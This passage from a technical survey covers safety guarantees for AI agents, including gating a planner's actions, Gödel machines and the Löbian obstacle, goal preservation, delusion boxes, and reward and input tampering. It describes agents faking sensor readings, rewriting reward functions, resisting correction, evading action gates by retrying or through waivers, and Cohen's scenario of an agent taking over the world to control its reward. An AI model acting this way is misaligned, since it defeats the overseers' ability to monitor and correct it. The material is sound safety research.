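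The premise is hard to establish. The learner counts transitions in simulation runs where the true states are known, and a second theorem shows that the ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of samples goes to infinity. The theorem does not guarantee that the ranges contain the true probabilities after any given number of samples. It also assumes that the learner has the right list of states, which comes from the designers' knowledge of the system. If the simulator misrepresents the camera, more samples will not correct the error, because the model is learned from the simulator.

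In one experiment, a robot observes another robot's position, and a monitor estimates the risk of a collision. A monitor with single learned probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the runs, while one with probability ranges nearly always overestimated it. The ranges helped most in states that rarely occur, where single probabilities based on a handful of samples sometimes made a high risk look low. The ranges stayed wide in those states, which kept the reported risk high.

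Skurka and colleagues also deliberately broke the premise by withholding some state variables from the learner. In one benchmark, a game of snakes and ladders, the monitor with ranges then underestimated the risk in many runs, though in fewer than the monitor without ranges. On the largest models, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one. The results support the method where designers have identified the relevant variables and can sample enough runs. They do not show how well a simulator's states match those of an actual airport.

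### Gates on proposed actions

An alarm helps only if something acts on it. In the Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, an unverified controller runs the machine while a switch checks its commands. If a command is unacceptable, a verified fallback controller takes over. ModelPlex uses the same arrangement. Shields, which come from research on reinforcement learning, work on systems with a finite number of states and allow only actions certified in advance for the current state. In their basic forms, both Simplex and shields assume the state they receive is correct, although some newer shields account for measured errors in perception.

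This approach is attractive because engineers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the safety argument, which concerns only the gate and the fallback. Wan and colleagues ask when this is true if a learned policy or a language-model planner makes the proposals and the gate has only sensor readings. They first show that a natural design fails.

In that design, the gate tests each proposed action separately and admits an unsafe one at most 5% of the time. But planners usually propose another action after a refusal. Suppose that every available action is unsafe, that the gate admits each with probability 0.05, and that its errors are independent. The probability that it admits at least one unsafe action is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, in ten attempts and about 0.92 in fifty. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to defeat the gate, as long as its proposals are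 varied.

The increase depends on how the errors are related. If one misreading of the state makes the gate admit all ten actions or none, the probability stays at 5%. If at most one test can go wrong at a time, the probability reaches 50%. The 5% figure describes a single test, so on its own it does not limit the risk of a planner that may retry.

Wan and colleagues instead have the gate determine the set of permitted actions before it checks any proposal. Let C be the set of states that the readings have not yet excluded. For each state x, let A(x) be the set of actions that are safe in x and leave the fallback able to take over. The gate may admit only actions in A(x) for every x in C. If no action qualifies, or the planner proposes one outside the permitted set, the fallback takes over.

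Suppose the tank's limit is 100 litres, C is the range from 93 to 98 litres, and every safe level also leaves the fallback able to act. Adding just under 7 litres would be safe if the tank held 93, but the gate admits only additions under 2 because the tank might hold 98. If a better gauge narrows the range to 93–95, the gate can admit any addition under 5. A narrower range gives the planner more freedom, but safety depends on whether the range contains the true level. If it does, every permitted action is safe, however many actions the planner proposes.

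Over a whole run, the probability of a violation is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η,

where

- Γ is a limit on the probability that the true state is outside C at any step of the run;
- ε_t is a limit on the probability that the gate, at step t, admits an action that is not safe throughout C;
- η is a limit on the probability that the design-time argument for the fallback and the permitted actions fails.

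If the gate computes the set by a fixed rule without random sampling, every ε_t is zero. If Γ is 0.001 and η is 0.0001, for example, at most about 11 runs in 10,000 then violate the specification. This holds for any planner, even one that has access to the true state and tries to cause harm. Simplex is the special case in which C contains only the true state, so Γ is zero and only η remains.

The theorem requires that the planner have no route to the machine except through the gate. A waiver can create another route without extra wiring. If the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a planner that always reports high confidence is never checked. A planner can safely suggest narrowing the certified set of actions, because removing actions cannot make the set unsafe.

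Most of the remaining difficulty is in Γ, which replaces the limit on the gauge's error as the sensing assumption. Wan and colleagues warn of two common mistakes in calculating it. If an estimate covers thirteen quantities with separate 95% intervals, and the errors are independent, all thirteen intervals are right only 51% of the time. And if the range misses the true state with probability 0.001 at each step, adding these probabilities over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 1 on the chance of a miss, which guarantees nothing. The gate also faces the earlier trade-off between unsafe admissions and needless refusals, so weak sensors lead to frequent use of the fallback.

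The value of Γ must also hold for every planner, or engineers can't replace the planner freely as promised. A range that follows from strict limits on sensor noise meets this condition if the limits are correct, but a range calibrated on runs with one planner may not. For example, if engineers measured a camera's errors on test flights along the middle of an approach path, a new planner that flies closer to the edge may take the aircraft to places where the camera is less accurate.

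## Proofs in self-modifying agents

The gates that Wan and colleagues describe stay the same when engineers replace the planner behind them. A self-modifying agent, by contrast, can rewrite its whole program, including the part that decides which rewrites to allow, so a proof about it has to cover programs that nobody has written yet. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that searches for such proofs and rewrites its code only when it finds one. The design is mathematical, and Schmidhuber left open how to build a practical version.

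### How a Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine is a computer in an environment. The string of bits s(t) is everything the computer stores at time t, and Env(t) is the state of the environment. (Schmidhuber calls s the machine's "state", but it is the contents of a computer, not the state of the world.) A fixed function F determines what the computer stores next:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)).

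One part of s holds the latest input from the environment, and another holds the latest output, such as a control signal for a robot. A third part, p, is the software.

At the start, p contains two programs that run side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, tries out small programs that construct proofs. It works in phases, doubling each small program's time limit from one phase to the next, and gives longer limits to those the designers consider more promising. Each small program can also propose new code, called the switchprog, for the machine.

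The proofs start from axioms that the designers write into p.

| Group of axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the stored bits, apart from inputs |
| Reward | What each input event is worth, and what computing and acting cost |
| Environment | Which inputs the environment may produce in response to outputs |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of bits |
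| Initial state | What the computer stores at the start, including its own software |
| Utility | The quantity that the machine should maximise |

The searcher is looking for a proof of a *target theorem*, which has the form

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

Here u is the utility and t₁ is a time in the near future. The switchbit starts at 0. If the machine sets it to 1, the switchprog takes over at t₁. If it stays at 0, the old program keeps running and searching. The target theorem is therefore that switching to the new program now yields more expected utility than continuing the search.

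The right-hand side includes the value of every better program that the old one might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is "globally optimal", because if waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it. His theorem requires that designers be able to write u as a formula and that the axioms be consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction.

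Consistency is a weak condition, since an axiom can be false without contradicting the others. If the axioms wrongly state that a tank's inlet adds no water, the machine can prove that opening the inlet does no harm. The switch is then optimal in the environment the axioms describe, which may differ from the one the machine is in.

### Where the reward is

Schmidhuber's usual utility is expected future reward:

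u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

The sum runs from the present to T, the end of the machine's life. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ. This distribution describes how the environment reacts, and the machine may have only partial information about it. The paper defines r(t) as a "reward input (encoded within s(t))", so the reward is a number inside the computer.

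One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms states that the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 of s are both 1, where only external inputs can change those bits. The axiom does not specify what outside the computer causes the input. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot being punished for bumping into an obstacle, but the axiom assigns a value to the input event, so a robot with a broken bump sensor loses no reward in a collision.

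Suppose a Gödel machine controls the tank. It receives 1 unit of reward at each step when the gauge reads between 90 and 95 litres, and pays a little for each computation. Then the gauge sticks at 92. The reward now arrives whatever the water does, so a program that leaves the inlet open and stops computing earns more than one that keeps controlling the level. A program that leaves the inlet shut earns just as much, because the utility function does not distinguish the two. If the axioms imply that the gauge has stuck, the machine can prove the target theorem for the program with the open inlet and switch to it. The theorem is true and the switch is optimal, but the tank overflows. (An agent might also cause such a fault itself, by seizing its own reward channel.)

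The formula for u uses Env only to predict the reward inputs. Two environments that will deliver the same rewards therefore have the same utility, even if the tank overflows in one of them.

The machine can use sensor readings in its proofs. An instruction called state2theorem turns the current contents of any readable part of s into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at time 7,775,555". This is sound for stored bits, since the machine has just read them. But if the bits hold a gauge reading, the theorem establishes only that the computer received the number 60. Proving that there are 60 litres of water also requires an environment axiom.

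The machine's designers supply those axioms. Schmidhuber allows them to range from the very weak assumption that inputs follow some computable probability distribution to a complete description of a predictable environment. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but they support fewer proofs about the tank.

### A utility function that mentions the water

Schmidhuber presents expected reward only as a typical choice. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, he describes the goal as an arbitrary utility function that the user defines. Since u may depend on Env, the designers could count good water levels instead of good readings:

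u_w(s, Env) = E_μ[number of steps from now to T with 90 ≤ level(Env) < 100 | s, Env].

The target theorem is then about the tank, and the guarantee becomes a conditional guarantee about states. Schmidhuber leaves the set of environment states open, so the designers must add a description of those states and a function, level, that gives the litres of water in each. They also need axioms that relate the level to inputs and outputs, for instance that the gauge errs by at most 2 litres and that each opening of the inlet adds between 1 and 3 litres. Somebody has to check that these axioms are true of the actual tank, which the machine cannot do by proof because it receives only readings.

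A false axiom can do more damage in a self-modifying agent than in the proofs about controllers. If the gauge sticks at 60, then by the fifth opening no water level fits both the readings and these axioms, as in the earlier tank example. A Gödel machine can turn the readings and its own commands into theorems, which then contradict its axioms. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any rewrite, including a disastrous one.

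Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these conflicts, because an unexpected observation does not necessarily contradict a prediction with a probability below 1. He also suggests that probabilities may be the most realistic way to treat the computer itself, since any physical hardware makes errors. The designers would then need to know how often gauges stick, which they can only learn from experience with gauges.

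### Why a proof system cannot vouch for itself

Even with true axioms, the machine may be unable to find the proofs it needs when the new program also relies on proofs. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve further ones in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this "tiling", after a pattern that repeats across a floor. Their most direct formalisation ran into a problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

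*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent that has a fallback action for every observation. A component called the suggester, which may be unreliable, can propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof in a formal theory T and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it isn't. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback.

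Now suppose that the suggester proposes to replace the agent with a successor of the same design. The successor has a new suggester, a fallback policy at least as good as the present one, and the same theory T. The rewrite looks safe, and the obvious argument for it is this:

1. The successor will take either its fallback action or an action that T proves to be at least as good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
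3. The successor will therefore do at least as well as its fallback.

The first step follows from the successor's code. The agent cannot establish the second. It does not know which proofs the successor will find, so it needs a general principle, "if T proves φ, then φ". Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows how little of that principle T can prove about itself. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", it states that

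**if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. The proof of this uses a sentence ψ, constructed by Gödel's methods, that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".

1. If T proves ψ, it proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can check its own proof of ψ. It therefore proves φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
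2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combined with the first step, this means that T proves □ψ → φ.
3. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
4. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, T proves φ.

In the agent's case, φ is a statement such as "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback". If T could prove that each such statement is true whenever T proves it, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst possible policy. An agent that uses a consistent theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot justify the rewrite by this argument.

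Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions this permits. An agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. If it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the goal is met, so waiting is acceptable. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button at once. Any remedy for the Löbian obstacle must therefore avoid reintroducing the paradox.

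### What this means for the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines meet the same obstacle, since a Gödel machine that rewrites itself into another with the same axioms would have to prove those axioms sound. The target theorem adds a second difficulty because it compares the new program with continuing the search. The machine cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the continuing search could "prove" anything and might happen to approve the best program. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it has trouble proving that switching is strictly better.

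Some rewrites avoid both difficulties. Schmidhuber describes an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, but the machine's initial program spends a long time on preparations that earn nothing. Each step of delay loses reward that no later program can recover, and a program that only presses a lever uses no proofs. The machine can therefore prove that it should switch to the lever-pressing program without showing that its own axioms can be trusted.

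Schmidhuber accepted from the start that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. The objection does not refute his optimality theorem, which covers only switches for which the machine has found a proof. It does show that such proofs may be rare for the rewrites that matter most to self-improvement, namely those that keep a proof searcher.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is a chain of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory be the one before it plus the axiom that whatever the earlier theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

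Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, but only theorems of the form "for every time n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check ψ(n) for each n. An example is "up to time n, the AI has not destroyed the world". "Somebody presses the button at some time" does not have this form, because no finite period of waiting refutes it. To fit expected utility into this form, Fallenstein and Soares give later rewards less and less weight. A finite calculation can then put an upper bound on how much all rewards after a given time could add.

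Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. One shows that such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given two assumptions:

- The utility of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour.
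- If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, the agent also judges each of its actions to be at least as good as the action it would have taken.

Demski and colleagues call the result unsatisfying because it depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. Probabilistic systems can also still have problems with self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier one, by Christiano and others, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The online post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes the probabilistic case as far less explored than the case of proof-based agents that hand over to successors a finite number of times.

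With a complete solution to the problem, an agent could approve an endless series of successors, each inheriting the same goal formula. If that formula adds up reward inputs, the thousandth successor would still maximise a number inside a computer. If it refers to the water level, the successors also need an axiom about the gauge, which they can inherit whether or not it is true.

The proofs in this research relate one program to the next, much as Cohn's proofs related one description of the Viper chip to another. Fallenstein and Soares put nearly everything their agent assumes about the environment into the definition of expected utility, including the probability that something outside will interfere with the agent's internal workings. They do not consider formal logic a good tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but they expect future systems to use it to reason about source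 code. The probabilities in Demski and colleagues' theorems are the agent's subjective beliefs, so these results also concern what the agent expects to happen.

### Which agents keep their utility function

An agent that maximises a formula might also change it. In 2008 Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will generally preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

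Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent in a model where every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function.

| Agent | Utility function that it uses to judge the future | Policy that it expects to follow | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Adopts a utility function that is always at its maximum |
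| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Makes only rewrites that keep its actions optimal by its first utility function |

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant utility of 1 has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If good play earns 0.3 per step on average, its total value is 3, so the hedonistic agent sends the command. The realistic agent judges the command by its original utility function. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and might earn only 0.1 per step, for a total value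 of 1, so it keeps playing chess instead.

The theorem about realistic agents is stronger than an earlier result by Hibbard, who showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes in situations that the agent actually reaches. They assume that the agent knows what each rewrite would do and that its rewrites do not directly affect what it observes. Their agents also maximise expected utility exactly, with unlimited computation and no need for proofs, so they do not face the Löbian obstacle.

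The utility functions in this model depend on the history of the agent's actions and *percepts*, which are the readings it receives from the environment. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out a realistic agent altering the chess program to report high rewards in games the agent is not winning. The utility function would stay the same, but its input would no longer reflect the game.

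Goal preservation can make such a fault harder to repair. Suppose that designers learn after the gauge sticks that they should have rewarded the water level instead of the reading. A realistic agent resists the correction because a successor with the new utility function would achieve less utility under the old one. Similarly, Schmidhuber's machine can change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the present one. He intended this rule to exclude "bogus" functions with large rewards, but it also excludes an improved function if adopting it has no advantage under the old one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that protection against self-modification is of little use if the original utility function is bad.

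### The Gödel machine and language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Yuan and Zhang relate this theory to language models. Kleene's second recursion theorem implies that a program can obtain a complete description of itself and compute with it. They use this theorem to construct programs that simulate their own operation and choose changes to their own code. They prove that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines in the rewrites they make, so Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee also applies to them. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

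An equivalence of this kind transfers both the guarantee and its conditions. For a language model, the counterpart of r(t) might be a score on a set of test questions. Under the theorem, a rewrite would then be optimal for the expected score. Relating that score to how well the model serves its users would require a further premise.

The guarantee also does not yet cover the language models that people use. The construction requires a model to have complete access to its own structure and the power to change it, and Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have either. They also report that the developers of practical self-improving systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced proofs with benchmark tests and statistical estimates.

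## Agents whose goals are readings and agents whose goals are states

An agent that protects its utility function from all changes can still raise its utility by altering its sensor readings. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which ideal agents would do this. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its past actions and readings.

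### The delusion box

The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own readings before it receives them. If the environment sends the reading oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program that the agent chooses as part of each action. At first d leaves the readings unchanged. An agent in charge of the tank could set d to "always 92" and would then receive 92 whatever the water did.

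Ring and Orseau compare four agents.

| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward number that arrives with each reading | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined on readings, as early as possible | Yes, to produce the readings that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next reading correctly | Yes, to replace its readings with a predictable sequence |
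| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, because its own fake readings teach it little |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to a box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone.

1. With the box, the agent expects at least P per step, because a working box delivers a reward of 1.
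2. Without the box, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). This generously assumes the maximum reward in every world that has no box.
3. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is about 0.67 if the reward for ordinary work is 0.5 per step, and about 0.91 if it is 0.9. Raising this reward only delays the tampering, because exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary.

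The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because each step of delay halves its utility. Suppose its goal is a gauge reading of 92, which takes ten steps of pumping or one step with a box. Trying the box is then better if the probability that the box exists is above 2⁻⁹, or 1 in 512.

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "arguments" because the results are not full proofs. They add that building the agent as a Gödel machine would not prevent it from using the delusion box. The reinforcement-learning agent keeps its other readings, since it only has to overwrite the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they receive from the world, so they can no longer observe it.

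An agent that has set its reward to 1 can still lose that reward if the environment can overwrite its program. Ring and Orseau examine a simple case in which the program either stays intact or turns into one that always does the same thing. In this case, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. Hibbard (2011) objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* that this agent's utility function is very specialised. Someone who wants a tank kept full, for example, needs an agent with a different goal.

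### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard begins his answer with the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgment on a mental model built from past observations, and he proposes that an agent should compute its utility in the same way.

Let h be the agent's history of actions and readings. The two kinds of utility are

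reading-based: u(h) = the latest reward in h

model-based: u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

Here q is the world model that best explains the history, with a preference for short models, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states. The function u_q gives the utility of each z, and the sum weights each utility by the probability of its z. For the tank, u_q might be 1 if the water level in z is now between 90 and 95 litres, and 0 otherwise. The model-based utility is then the model's probability that the level is in that range.

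Suppose the agent can place a picture of a gauge showing 92 in front of the camera that reads the real gauge. Under the reading-based utility, this gives a utility of 1 at every step. The model-based agent's history includes placing the picture, so its model no longer treats the reading of 92 as evidence about the water. If the agent can keep the level in range 95% of the time with a clear view and 60% without one, the picture lowers its expected utility from 0.95 to 0.6. This is why Hibbard makes the utility depend on actions as well as readings.

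Hibbard supports the proposal with two small examples. In one, the environment holds a single bit, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it guesses the next value correctly. With an honest sensor, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its readings, it can only guess at random and averages 0.5. In the other example, no sensor reports the variable that matters, so the agent must infer it from two variables it can observe. Hibbard proves that, once the agent has learned the correct model, it does not falsify its readings there either.

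In both examples, the agent is rewarded for correct guesses, which gives it a direct reason to keep its sensors working. Hibbard acknowledges that he has no general proof, and he notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model places no extra value on further readings. Such an agent gains nothing by faking a reading, but it also has no reason to maintain the gauge.

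The agent's model comes from readings. Hibbard points out that the symbol in the formula for the unobserved variable refers to a variable in the agent's model, not to the one in the environment. The agent's actions and readings are the same for the tank whose gauge sticks at 60 and the tank whose supply pipe is blocked, so h is the same, and so is u(h). A model-based utility removes a motive for falsifying readings, but it does not supply information that the readings lack. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* warns that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than self-delusion, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

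### Finding the water in the model

Designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only supply a description, such as "the amount of water in the tank", and rely on the agent to match it to something in the model. Hibbard accepts that the description may match nothing, but he expects this to be manageable in the physical world, where designers know roughly what kinds of objects an agent will encounter.

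A successful match can still fail later if the agent replaces its model with a better one. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms, its goal is no longer defined. A goal defined on readings avoids this problem because the possible sequences of readings are the same under every model. But de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about changes in the environment, for which a reward signal is only a proxy.

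He proposes to translate the goal with a function φ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until the models closely match. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same readings.

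De Blanc tested this on a robot that believes its corridor has four cells and then learns that it has five. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither", and its goal is to stand at the right end. The best of ten runs matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). The goal then translates as it should, to standing at the right end of the longer corridor.

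If the goal were "stand in the second cell from the left", the same φ would give the second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. No sensor reading identifies either cell uniquely, so the translation can only assign some utility to both.

A goal about water is harder to translate from an old model to a new one. Suppose the old model has a single quantity, the level, and the new one separates the water from the float that drives the gauge. The new state "96 litres, float stuck at 60" could be translated as "level 96", which preserves the effect of opening the inlet, or as "level 60", which preserves the reading. De Blanc's criterion adds up both kinds of mismatch and picks the translation with the smaller total, which may not be the one the designers would want. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped it would prompt others to work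 on the problem.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

An agent might instead learn its goal from rewards. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) study an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. They find that the agent can never separate the message about its goal from what the message refers to. For example, if people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

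Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program turns the camera's image into the agent's reward. Two models explain all the rewards so far:

- In the **distal model**, the reward is the number on the box.
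- In the **proximal model**, the reward is the number that the camera sees.

They differ only if something comes between the box and the camera. The argument that an advanced agent will end up with the proximal model and act on it has five premises.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it takes into account what it could gain from information.
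3. It does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
5. The agent is able to gain lasting control over what the camera sees.

The test could be a sheet of paper with a different number on it, held in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent correctly concludes that the reward is whatever number the camera records. Under this proximal model, the best long-term plan is to make sure that nobody can ever interfere with the camera's view. Cohen thinks this would involve taking over the world, if possible.

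An example shows how the premises about planning, plausibility and the reward lost by testing work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, controlling the camera's view would earn 1, and the agent loses one step's reward by testing. If the proximal model has probability p and n steps remain, testing raises expected reward when p × 0.4 × n > 0.6, or n > 1.5/p. More than 150 steps must remain if p = 0.01, and more than 1.5 billion if p is one in a billion.

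This arithmetic also suggests where the argument can fail. Cohen thinks premise 3 is false for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and people who score the game. He has also designed an agent that violates premise 2, and believes this could make it safe. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little to gain from the test, which would be worth running only if p were above 0.3. Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including such short-sighted agents, imitation of people and aversion to risk, but have concerns about all of them.

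One of the interviewers suggested holding up the sheet of paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would have to send this message too, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model then becomes "the number that the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which still fits all the data. This model is slightly more complicated, and Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether designers could make it so complicated that an agent would never consider it.

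A more basic objection, mentioned in the introduction to the Hear This Idea interview, is that training by reward may not produce a system that tries to obtain reward. If so, the argument applies to ideal agents that choose actions to maximise reward, but not necessarily to the systems that reinforcement learning produces. Premise 1 is also weaker for narrow tasks. Cohen grants that a system might do some of these well without explicitly reasoning about what it should achieve.

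Hibbard's agent does not learn its goal from rewards, so the argument does not apply to it directly. But the agent still has to match the phrase "the amount of water" to a variable. If the gauge has always worked, its display has always agreed with the amount of water, so past data alone cannot show which of the two the designers meant.

### Reward tampering in causal diagrams

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent tampers by sending a program to a box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead makes tampering part of the state of the world. ("Wireheading" refers to experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate an electrode in their own brains.) In each state s, a function d_s turns an inner reward ř into the reward the agent observes, r = d_s(ř). The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, so an agent with a broken reward sensor might receive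 1 for every value of ř.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and separate the places where an agent can interfere. They draw causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first may affect the second directly. An agent has an "instrumental goal" to change a quantity if it is able to change it and the change would increase its reward. This requires a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions, through the quantity, to a reward. For the tank, three paths matter:

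- **action → water → reading → reward**: the agent fills the tank to 92 litres, as its designers intended;
- **action → reward function → reward**: the agent rewrites the code that pays 1 for readings between 90 and 95;
- **action → link between water and reading → reading → reward**: the agent puts a picture in front of the gauge.

Everitt and colleagues call the second path reward-function tampering and the third input tampering. If a design removes a path, the agent has no instrumental goal to use it, however capable it becomes. But a diagram that contains the path does not prove that the agent has such a goal, because an arrow means only that one quantity *may* affect another.

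Their example for the reward function is a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain squares.

| How the agent evaluates its plans | Remaining incentive | What it does in the grid |
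|---|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at each future step | To tamper with the function | Makes rocks and diamonds both worth 1 and collects both |
| By its present function, taking into account that later changes will alter its behaviour | To preserve the function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present function, as if that function would always guide its actions | None towards the function | Neither avoids the user nor changes the function, and gathers diamonds |
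| By the user's true wishes, inferred from the user's corrections | To learn more about those wishes | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| By the function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of acting | To learn more about that function | Predicts the user's correction and gathers diamonds |

The agent in the second row is the "realistic" agent from the research on self-modification, which resists correction. The agent in the third row accepts correction because it plans without considering how a new reward function would affect its later actions. For the same reason, it does not protect a good reward function from accidents.

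Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. The result for the third row requires that the reward function have no direct effect on anything outside the agent. This fails if other people can inspect the function, because an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The result also requires that the reward in a future state depend only on that state. Everitt and colleagues expect that such assumptions will often hold only in part, and present the diagrams as a way to notice them.

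In the fourth row, the agent needs a rule relating the user's corrections to the user's wishes. The intended reward never appears in the data, so the agent cannot learn this rule from data and the designers must supply it. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Even if the rule is correct, the agent might seek information by unacceptable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

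Stopping an agent from rewriting its reward function doesn't stop it from tampering with its observations. In a second grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent covers all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

One of two remedies that Everitt and colleagues consider is a reward function whose input is the entire history of actions and readings. If some fixed course of action reliably completes the task, a function that rewards only that course does not reward tampering. But designers who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly.

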